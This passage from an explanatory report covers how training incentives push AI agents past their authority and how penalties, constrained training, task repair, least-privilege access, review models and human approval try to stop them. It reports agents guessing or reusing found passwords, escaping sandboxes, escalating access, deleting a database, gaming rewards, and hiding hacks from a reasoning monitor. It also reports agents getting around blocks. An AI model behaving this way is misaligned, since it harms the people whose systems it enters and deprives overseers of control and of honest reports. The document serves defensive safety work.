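and searching beats it only if $P$ exceeds 2.8, nearly three times the value of the invoice. More generally, the penalty has to exceed 0.28 divided by the detection rate, so at a detection rate of 1% it would have to exceed 28.

False alarms raise the minimum penalty. If the detector also flags 2% of honest searches, the penalty must exceed 3.5. If it flags searches as often as guesses, no penalty is large enough.

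GRPO can also limit the effect of a large penalty, because it divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. In a group of ten, no attempt can score more than three standard deviations below the average, however large $P$ is. In the original example, two of the ten attempts were guesses. If developers catch neither guess, the two have an average credit of +0.54. If they catch one, even a very large penalty lowers that average only to −1.33. They catch neither 81% of the time, so the overall average is about +0.18 and training still encourages guessing. To prevent this, developers would have to catch more than about 15% of guesses or use one of the later versions of GRPO that leave out the division.

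### Paying for a useful question

If a useful question also earns 0.4, asking nets 0.395 after its five steps, and guessing scores lower than asking once $P$ exceeds 0.85. Rewarding this authorised alternative cuts the penalty needed to deter guessing by about 70%.

The drawback is that the agent now asks whenever its authorised route is worth less than 0.395, and people delegate work partly to avoid such questions. It won't start a 100-step search unless the search works at least 49.5% of the time. If the principal is busy and a question is really worth only 0.1 to them, an agent that asks instead of making a search worth 0.35 wastes 0.25.

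These figures assume that the agent follows only one route per run, but in practice it could search first and ask only if the search failed. Such an agent will try any 100-step search that works more than about 17% of the time, so it asks too early much less often.

But the agent can also guess first and ask afterwards. That earns 0.6775 before any penalty, 0.2825 more than asking straight away, so the penalty must exceed 2.825 to deter it, and the reduction in the required penalty is lost. Withholding the reward for a question after a detected guess would lower this threshold only to about 2.6, because developers miss nine guesses in ten. This may be a problem in practice, since the violation came first in most AuthorizationBench runs that contained both a question and a violation.

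### A limit instead of a price

A fixed penalty sets a price on violations, and training will favour paying it whenever the result is worth more. Constrained optimisation sets a limit instead. The developers look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_g(\pi) \le \varepsilon$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_g$ is the share of runs in which the agent exceeds its authority, and $\varepsilon$ is the share the developers will tolerate. A common way to solve this is to subtract an adjustable penalty $\lambda$ for each violation and update it as training goes on:

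$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_g - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it.

With the original reward for asking, the penalty for a detected guess would rise automatically to about 2.8. If suppliers then chose weaker passwords and guesses worked 80% of the time, guessing would earn 0.58 more reward than searching. A fixed penalty of 3 would no longer be enough to deter guessing, but the adjustable one would keep rising to about 5.8. Developers therefore need to know only how many violations they can accept, without working out how tempting each shortcut is.

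Eitan Altman set out the theory in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a language model. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then adjusted the weight on harm during training. Over three rounds, the share of harmful replies to their test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. These were single replies, which are much easier to check than a thousand-step task.

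The limit covers only the violations that developers can measure. If they detect 10% of guesses, a limit that allows detected guesses in 0.1% of runs allows actual guesses in 1% of runs. The limit also applies to the average across tasks, so an agent that never oversteps on 95% of tasks but oversteps in 20% of runs on the rest would meet a 1% limit. Both ImpossibleBench and the authorisation benchmarks found that violations cluster on particular tasks, so separate limits for different kinds of task would probably work better than one overall limit.

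If the limit is set at zero instead, the penalty can never fall, and every false alarm raises it until the agent does best by doing nothing.

### Older penalties for side effects

Someone has to define a violation before it can be detected. Before language-model agents, researchers tried to avoid the need for such definitions by penalising any large change to the world, so that a robot would avoid breaking a vase even if nobody had told it to.

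*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures what an agent has made impossible. It compares the actual state $s_t$ with the state $s'_t$ that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(0,\ \rho(s'_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s)\bigr)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states and $\rho(x, s)$ is how easily the agent could get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is high. Moving the vase costs little, because the agent can move it back.

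Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020), measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. For each auxiliary goal $i$, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

$$\bigl|\,Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do at that goal after the action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. In small grid worlds, randomly chosen goals were enough to prevent several kinds of damage. Turner and colleagues later got good results with a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a larger game in which careless moves destroy living patterns.

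The two penalties treat a guessed password differently. Relative reachability penalises only lost options, so it would penalise the gym assistant for cancelling a reservation it couldn't restore. It wouldn't penalise a successful login, which opens up new options and closes none. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses, so it would discourage the agent from acquiring access. But it would apply the same penalty if the principal gave the agent a new login. Neither formula includes whether anybody agreed to the action, which is the difference between guessing a password and being given one.

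Both methods also require estimating what the agent could do from each state and what would have happened without it. This is feasible in a simple grid world but not on the open internet, and no large developer appears to have announced training a language-model agent with either penalty. Developers now mostly use another model to judge whether an action was harmful. This is far less precise, but the judging model can at least consider whether the agent had permission.

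### Repairing the tasks

Another approach is to keep the reward unchanged and remove tasks where the agent can earn it only by taking a shortcut. Anthropic has found that training tasks that are easy to cheat on, or impossible without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired task to pass a new check before returning to training. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults such as broken setups and scoring that a model could exploit. But some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

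Two months earlier, Anthropic had undone three days of a model's training, partly because the model had gamed the honesty reward mentioned earlier. The model had also begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had apparently carried over from tasks that did. Restoring an earlier copy removed the habit, and Anthropic changed the tasks so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

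Anthropic wanted to find out what this work had prevented, so it trained the reward-seeking model mentioned earlier on 80 real tasks that it knew were exploitable. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies' systems. The same model had not misbehaved to this degree before the training, and neither did several released Claude models.

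This experiment is much better evidence that rewarded cheating can cause break-ins than OpenAI's retrospective review, because it includes a comparison. The model before training isn't a perfect control, since the trained model also had more reinforcement learning overall. But the released models had extensive reinforcement learning on a mostly repaired set of tasks, which suggests that the exploitable tasks made the difference. The experiment can't show how much harm a mix with only 10% faulty tasks would do.

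Finding the impossible tasks is difficult too. Deleting every task that no model has solved would also remove the hardest solvable ones, which may be the most useful for training. It would still leave in any impossible task that a model had appeared to solve by taking a shortcut.

### Credit for reporting failure

Some impossible tasks will therefore remain, and an agent needs a reason to stop when it meets one. An agent could easily abuse a fixed reward for saying "I couldn't do this" by saying it at the first step of every task.

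Developers could instead plant impossible tasks on purpose and pay for a report of failure only on those. Suppose 5% of tasks are planted, a correct report earns 1, and the agent solves 90% of the solvable tasks within 1,000 steps. At the start, reporting failure earns only 0.05 on average. After 1,000 steps without success, the chance that the task is impossible has risen to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 34\%$$

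so reporting now earns about 0.34. The credit becomes valuable just when a stuck agent would be most tempted to look for a way round.

Planted tasks also solve much of the detection problem. Nobody can pass one honestly, so a pass proves that the agent took a shortcut, and developers can withhold the reward. If a 20-step password guess gets a pass half the time, it now earns about 0.31 on average, slightly less than reporting failure, so developers wouldn't need a penalty in this example.

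Exercises like this may matter in practice, since Anthropic now thinks dropping a few similar ones from Mythos 5's training was a mistake.

OpenAI has tested a way to reward honesty after a violation. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers had a version of GPT-5 write a separate confession after each answer, listing any instructions it had broken. They scored the confession only for honesty and kept that score separate from the reward for the answer, so admitting a shortcut didn't lower the answer's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke a rule and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Confessions don't stop an agent from guessing a password, but they would help its principal find out. They could also raise the detection rate in training, though using them to punish the agent would remove its incentive to confess.

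### Google's accidental penalty

A more ambitious change is to have a reward model score how the agent carries out a task as well as the result. This restores the terms missing from the reward for many tasks at once, as long as the score reflects what the agent did. Google found out by accident what can happen when the score reflects what the agent wrote instead.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage containing the main figures. Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning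 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed hacks fell only from about 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. The 61% therefore doesn't measure a fall in cheating, or even in open cheating. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

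In a comparable Google run, the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty had probably suppressed them in the other run. OpenAI researchers reported a similar problem in 2025 after adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the training reward. A little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour, but under more pressure the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions.

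In the invoice example, suppose the penalty applies only when the agent writes that it is going to guess. Guessing openly then earns $0.48 - P$, searching earns 0.20, and guessing without comment earns 0.48, so no value of $P$ can make searching the best option. The earlier threshold of 2.8 depended on a fixed detection rate, but here training lowers that rate.

Penalties should therefore depend as far as possible on actions and their effects, such as which credential the agent used and whose system it entered. These are harder to change than words, because an agent can change what it says and still commit the same violation. Training can still favour any violations the detector misses, so developers also need some checks that never affect the reward to tell whether a penalty has worked.

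Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward is also difficult. Anthropic discovered that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on chains of thought, and it has since added technical safeguards.

### Permitting the shortcut in training

Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that training will reward some shortcuts whatever they do. If the prompt forbids a shortcut that training rewards, the model learns to disobey. Developers can avoid this by changing the prompt to allow the shortcut, for example by telling the model that in this exercise it may pass the tests however it likes. The shortcut still earns a reward, but the model is now following its instructions when it takes it.

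MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this in 2025 on models that learned to cheat at coding tasks. With a one-line change to the prompt, the models still cheated in over 99% of cases, but their misalignment in unrelated evaluations fell by 75–90%. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

The method reduces the spread of cheating but does not reduce the cheating itself. The benefit may also vary between models, as the wider misalignment did in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. The agent would still need to recognise that the permission has ended, and a user's instruction such as "do whatever it takes" could closely resemble the training prompt.

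Security exercises carry a further risk, because an agent that has learned that anything is allowed in an exercise has no strong reason to stay within bounds unless it knows it isn't in one. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while maintaining that they were simulated. A safer prompt would permit a specific shortcut on a specific machine and forbid everything else, though nobody seems to have published a test of this.

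### What the developers have announced

After the July intrusion, OpenAI announced changes at several stages of training. It is adding material on unauthorised access and destructive actions to pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it is using reward models to check for misaligned conduct in more of its tasks, and training models to be more honest about their actions and failures. It has also promised to set severity thresholds for intervening during a run, which might have stopped the rise in probing before it became a habit. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the new reward models will read the chain of thought.

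Anthropic promised more training on the behaviour that led to the malicious software package. It has also continued fixing training tasks and adding alignment exercises, which train a model to behave well.

| Change to training | Developer | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety material in pretraining | OpenAI | None with the announcement |
| Reward models that score conduct | OpenAI | None with the announcement |
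| Thresholds for interrupting a run | OpenAI | None with the announcement |
| More honesty about actions and failures | OpenAI | Earlier experiment with confessions |
| Repairing faulty tasks | Anthropic | Break-ins by a model trained on 80 exploitable tasks |
| More alignment exercises | Anthropic | Less biased reasoning on a held-out test |
| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic | 75–90% less misalignment in an experiment |

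The result for alignment exercises is the most relevant to the summer's incidents. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding more of these exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation the model hadn't trained on. The company thinks this may explain part of the improvement in its newer models. None of the results in the table measures how often an agent uses a credential without permission in ordinary work.

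Newer models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But developers change many things between one model and the next, so comparing finished models cannot show which change helped. Anthropic had a related difficulty after its Claude 4 models. It knew that its safety training needed to improve but did not at first know what was causing the failures.

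Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. This could help developers tell whether a model is learning unauthorised shortcuts from broken tasks, weak penalties or something they haven't yet considered.

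## Instructions, permissions and review during a task

Better training can make an unauthorised shortcut less likely, but no published method eliminates the tendency, so whoever runs an agent also has to limit what it can do during a task. Take the agent that is compiling a year's supplier invoices and has found the former bookkeeper's password on the shared drive. The manager's instructions, the limits on its access, a second model that checks its actions, or a person might stop it before it logs in to the accounting system.

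### Putting the scope in writing

The manager could have written, "Use only the shared drive. If an invoice isn't there, list it as missing." The first sentence limits the agent to the shared drive, so it rules out the login even if she never thought of it. A list of forbidden actions would have helped only if she had foreseen the handover note. The second sentence gives the agent an acceptable way to finish.

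Instructions like these sometimes work. A note from the operator forbidding access stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every replay of its attack on a real company. But PocketOS's agent deleted a database despite a standing instruction against destructive commands, and a reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three turns. Instructions also have to be accurate, and Anthropic's models were wrongly told in theirs that they had no internet access.

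OpenAI has reported a much larger effect. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. Such tests normally give research models a short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the task). When OpenAI instead used the harness and system prompt from its Codex product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of what it was with the generic prompt. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

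OpenAI calls this result preliminary. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it has results for only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Research harness | Codex harness |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 100 (baseline) | Not reported |
| Codex prompt | Not reported | Under 1 |

Running the two missing combinations would show how much the Codex prompt and the Codex harness each contributed to the drop from 100 to 1. If either one alone brought the rate down to 1, it would account for the whole drop. If each alone brought it down to 10, they would have contributed equally, since a tenth of a tenth is a hundredth. It's also possible that neither has any effect alone. For example, the prompt might tell the agent to ask before leaving its sandbox, while only the Codex harness gives it a way to ask.

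The answer matters to companies that use OpenAI's models in their own software, because they can easily copy a paragraph of instructions, but building a harness takes work. And if the Codex harness lowered the rate by blocking certain actions, the model may still try to exceed its authority as often as before, and might succeed where those actions aren't blocked.

OpenAI reports the reduction only as a ratio, so the remaining risk is unknown. If agents compromised outside systems in 10% of baseline runs, a hundredth of that rate would still mean 20 compromises in 20,000 runs. The harness is also uncertain, because OpenAI names Codex in one part of its technical report and ChatGPT in another.

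### Giving the agent less access

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this the principle of least privilege. Its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error without anyone having to predict what will go wrong.

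The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes least privilege in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, and applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an AI agent well. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists least privilege among the defences for agents that use tools, along with sandboxing, human approval and records of what the agent did.

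The invoice job requires the agent to read one folder. If the agent's account can't open anything else on the shared drive, the agent will probably never find the handover note.

The company can also limit access in time and purpose by issuing a key when the task starts that expires after an hour and works only for reading that folder. A key like this could not have been used to delete PocketOS's database. The harness can attach the key to the agent's requests without passing it to the model, so the model can't paste it anywhere.

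Keys that expire quickly are also less useful to strangers who find them. If the 14 Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents shared in July had expired an hour after Hugging Face issued them, all of them would probably have been useless by the time the agents found them. But programs that rely on short-lived keys have to keep requesting new ones.

Limiting the agent's own account doesn't stop it from using the bookkeeper's, because her password works for anyone who has it. Only the people who run the accounting system can fix that. They could have disabled her login when she left, as SP 800-53 instructs, or required a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone.

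Limits on failed logins help against guessing. In the earlier example, guessing a supplier's password took 20 steps and worked half the time. If those steps were 20 guesses from a list of 40 equally likely passwords, locking the account after five failures would cut the chance of success to 12.5%. The average training reward for guessing would then fall from 0.48 to 0.12, below the 0.20 for searching where permitted.

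NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), cap consecutive failures on an account at 100. A site that allowed the full 100 would not stop this agent, which has only 40 passwords to try. Lower limits make it more likely that an agent's wrong guesses will lock out the real user. Limiting failures also doesn't stop an agent from using a password it has found, since that password works the first time.

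Agents can also gain more access than they were given if the software that enforces their limits has a flaw. In June, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to turn their shared login to the package store into an administrator login. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and blocked the routes it knew were vulnerable, but within days agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI concluded that no single protection is fully robust, and that each needs others that work independently of it.

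Three safeguards that each miss 10% of violations will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones.

### Checking each action

The most obvious safeguard is to ask a person before every risky action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did this by default until August 2026. Users approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

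Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers working on their own systems may be more careful, but it's less clear that this lack of risk would explain the decline.

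In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model checks actions instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to the second model, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and then reasons at length about any action it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page don't reach it.

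One case Anthropic designed this system to block closely resembles the bookkeeper's password. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching its settings and configuration files for other tokens without asking.

In the invoice job, the agent could open the handover note without review, because that is only reading. The second model would review the login attempt and should block it, because the manager asked for a list and never mentioned the accounting system. But the model doesn't receive the contents of the note, so it can't determine whose password this is and might treat the agent's login as legitimate.

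Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the system missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for instance, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

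Claude Code's auto mode is much more likely to miss risky actions when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 risky actions that resulted (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

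The published rates imply that the second model never checked about 51 of the 115 missed actions, many of which were probably file edits. It still missed 70% of the risky actions it did check. A Claude model first labelled the actions as risky or safe, with some human verification, and even careful people might disagree about requests this vague. Still, Anthropic itself warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the system might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

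Anthropic later strengthened the system with help from Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions.

| Who checked | What they checked | Risky actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86% | Not reported |
| Second model | The same planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Second model | 52 real oversteps and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
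| Second model | 253 actions from vague requests | 81% | 20% |
| Second model, strengthened | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7%, down from 12% | Not reported |

The miss rate therefore depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated what the agent may do. A written scope guides the agent and also makes the second model more useful.

When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the run ends if nobody is there. A persistent agent therefore gets several attempts. If each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a model that blocks one login is likely to block a similar one. But Lian and colleagues found that agents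 got around denials far more often when the message suggested an alternative, so telling the agent to look for another route carries some risk.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, called auto-review, for actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI ran it on records from the July intrusion and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of false alarms, and old records can't show what the agents would have tried after a block.

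An intrusion can also consist of steps that each look harmless, so OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that examine an agent's chain of thought together with its sequence of actions. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule may matter as much as getting alerts sooner, because staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

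### Decisions for a person

Having the person review every action again would add little protection, because the testers missed almost all the planted commands that the second model missed. Of the 116 planted commands that the model let through, the testers refused only six.

People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks about something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users probably just preferred a different approach, but they must have read the plan to know that.

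A second model can also reduce the number of actions a person has to review. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions exceed the agent's authority. At the rates Anthropic measured on real work, the second model would block about 8 of these and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about 48 requests, one in six of them a violation, instead of 10,000 requests with one violation in a thousand. They would not see the two violations that the model missed.

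The request also has to reach someone who can grant permission. The office manager might approve the bookkeeper's login to meet her Friday deadline, but that decision belongs to the finance department. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar division for important actions, requiring two keys held by different people so that one mistake or deception isn't enough to authorize them. Unlike a
 prompt that only reads "Allow login?", a useful request would include the system, the account's owner and whether anyone could reverse the action.

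In AuthorizationBench, agents that asked their principal questions exceeded their authority less often, but an agent will seldom ask if it has learned in training that questions lower its reward.

### Actions that someone can undo

Some violations will get past every check, so it helps if people can reverse them. An agent can write an email as a draft for somebody else to send. Deleted files can stay in a holding area for 30 days before they are permanently removed. Backups can sit in a separate system that the agent's credentials can't access, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

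Delaying permanent deletion helps only if someone notices the missing file in time. If a user has a 10% chance each day of noticing, they will be able to recover the file 52% of the time with a 7-day delay and 96% of the time with a 30-day delay. For files that people open once a year, even 30 days may be too short.

Reversible actions also need less review, so Anthropic lets its agent edit project files without a check. This is reasonable for ordinary code, where the user can restore the earlier version. Restoring the file is weaker protection if another program has already acted on the edit, because it won't undo what that program did. Anthropic also found that some commands destroy work that has no earlier version to restore. Before such a command runs, the second model now receives a list of changes the user hasn't saved to the project's history.

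None of this would help much with the bookkeeper's password, because nobody can undo the login once the agent has logged in and read the December invoices. The same is true of a published password. A delay would have helped with the gym, which could have held the cancelled place for an hour and given it back.

### The developers' own rules

Developers also write general rules for their models, which matter most when the principal has given no instructions on a point. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its rules, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which aims to keep people in control of AI systems, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft puts human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail the task rather than break the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, as THE Journal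 reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), but a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

This ordering reverses that of an outcome reward, under which failing a task is the worst result. If a company rule allows only the finance department to use the accounting system, the agent must hand over a list without December. But the company may never have written such a rule. The agent then has to work out for itself where its authority ends, and a strict ranking of priorities doesn't help with that.

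OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The September 2025 edition says agents should have an agreed "scope of autonomy" covering acceptable subgoals and side effects and when to pause for approval. It also says they should take particular care over side effects that are hard to reverse. This would work well for the invoice job if the manager had agreed a scope that left out the accounting system. If she had only asked for a list, the agent would again have to infer the scope.

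Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it warns against motivated reasoning when Claude meets an obstacle such as a denied permission, and especially against concluding too readily that a safeguard doesn't apply or that a situation isn't real. It tells Claude that reporting a task as impossible within the stated limits is much better than subverting a safeguard. It also advises that pausing for confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

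All three documents lead to the same answer about the bookkeeper's password. Anthropic's constitution covers unwritten limits best, but it also leaves the most room for a model to reason its way past them. Months after Anthropic published it, Mythos 5 did what the constitution warns against and concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Publishing rules doesn't make a model follow them, but written rules can clarify what counts as a violation, for both training and review.

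### What the safeguards cost

Frequent requests for approval slow people down, and many respond by turning the requests off. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. About 62% of users have either disabled them at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Saltzer and Schroeder had already argued that protection must be easy to use, or people won't apply it routinely and correctly.

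With automated review, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Business users who chose to adopt auto mode also produce about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been more productive anyway, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

Auto mode is faster and doesn't seem less safe than manual approval as people actually use it. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible only if they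 review carefully, which the testers mostly did not.

False alarms matter more as tasks get longer. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a run of 1,000 actions will include about four wrongly blocked actions, and 98% of such runs will include at least one. If every block ended the run, agents would almost never finish long tasks. Letting the agent continue after a block avoids this, but also gives it more chances to get around a block that was correct.

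Waiting for a person can take much longer than any automated check, especially if the agent works overnight. But the agent can work on other parts of the task while it waits. In the invoice job, it can ask finance for the December invoices and compile the other eleven months in the meantime. If finance answers before Friday, asking will have caused the manager almost no delay.
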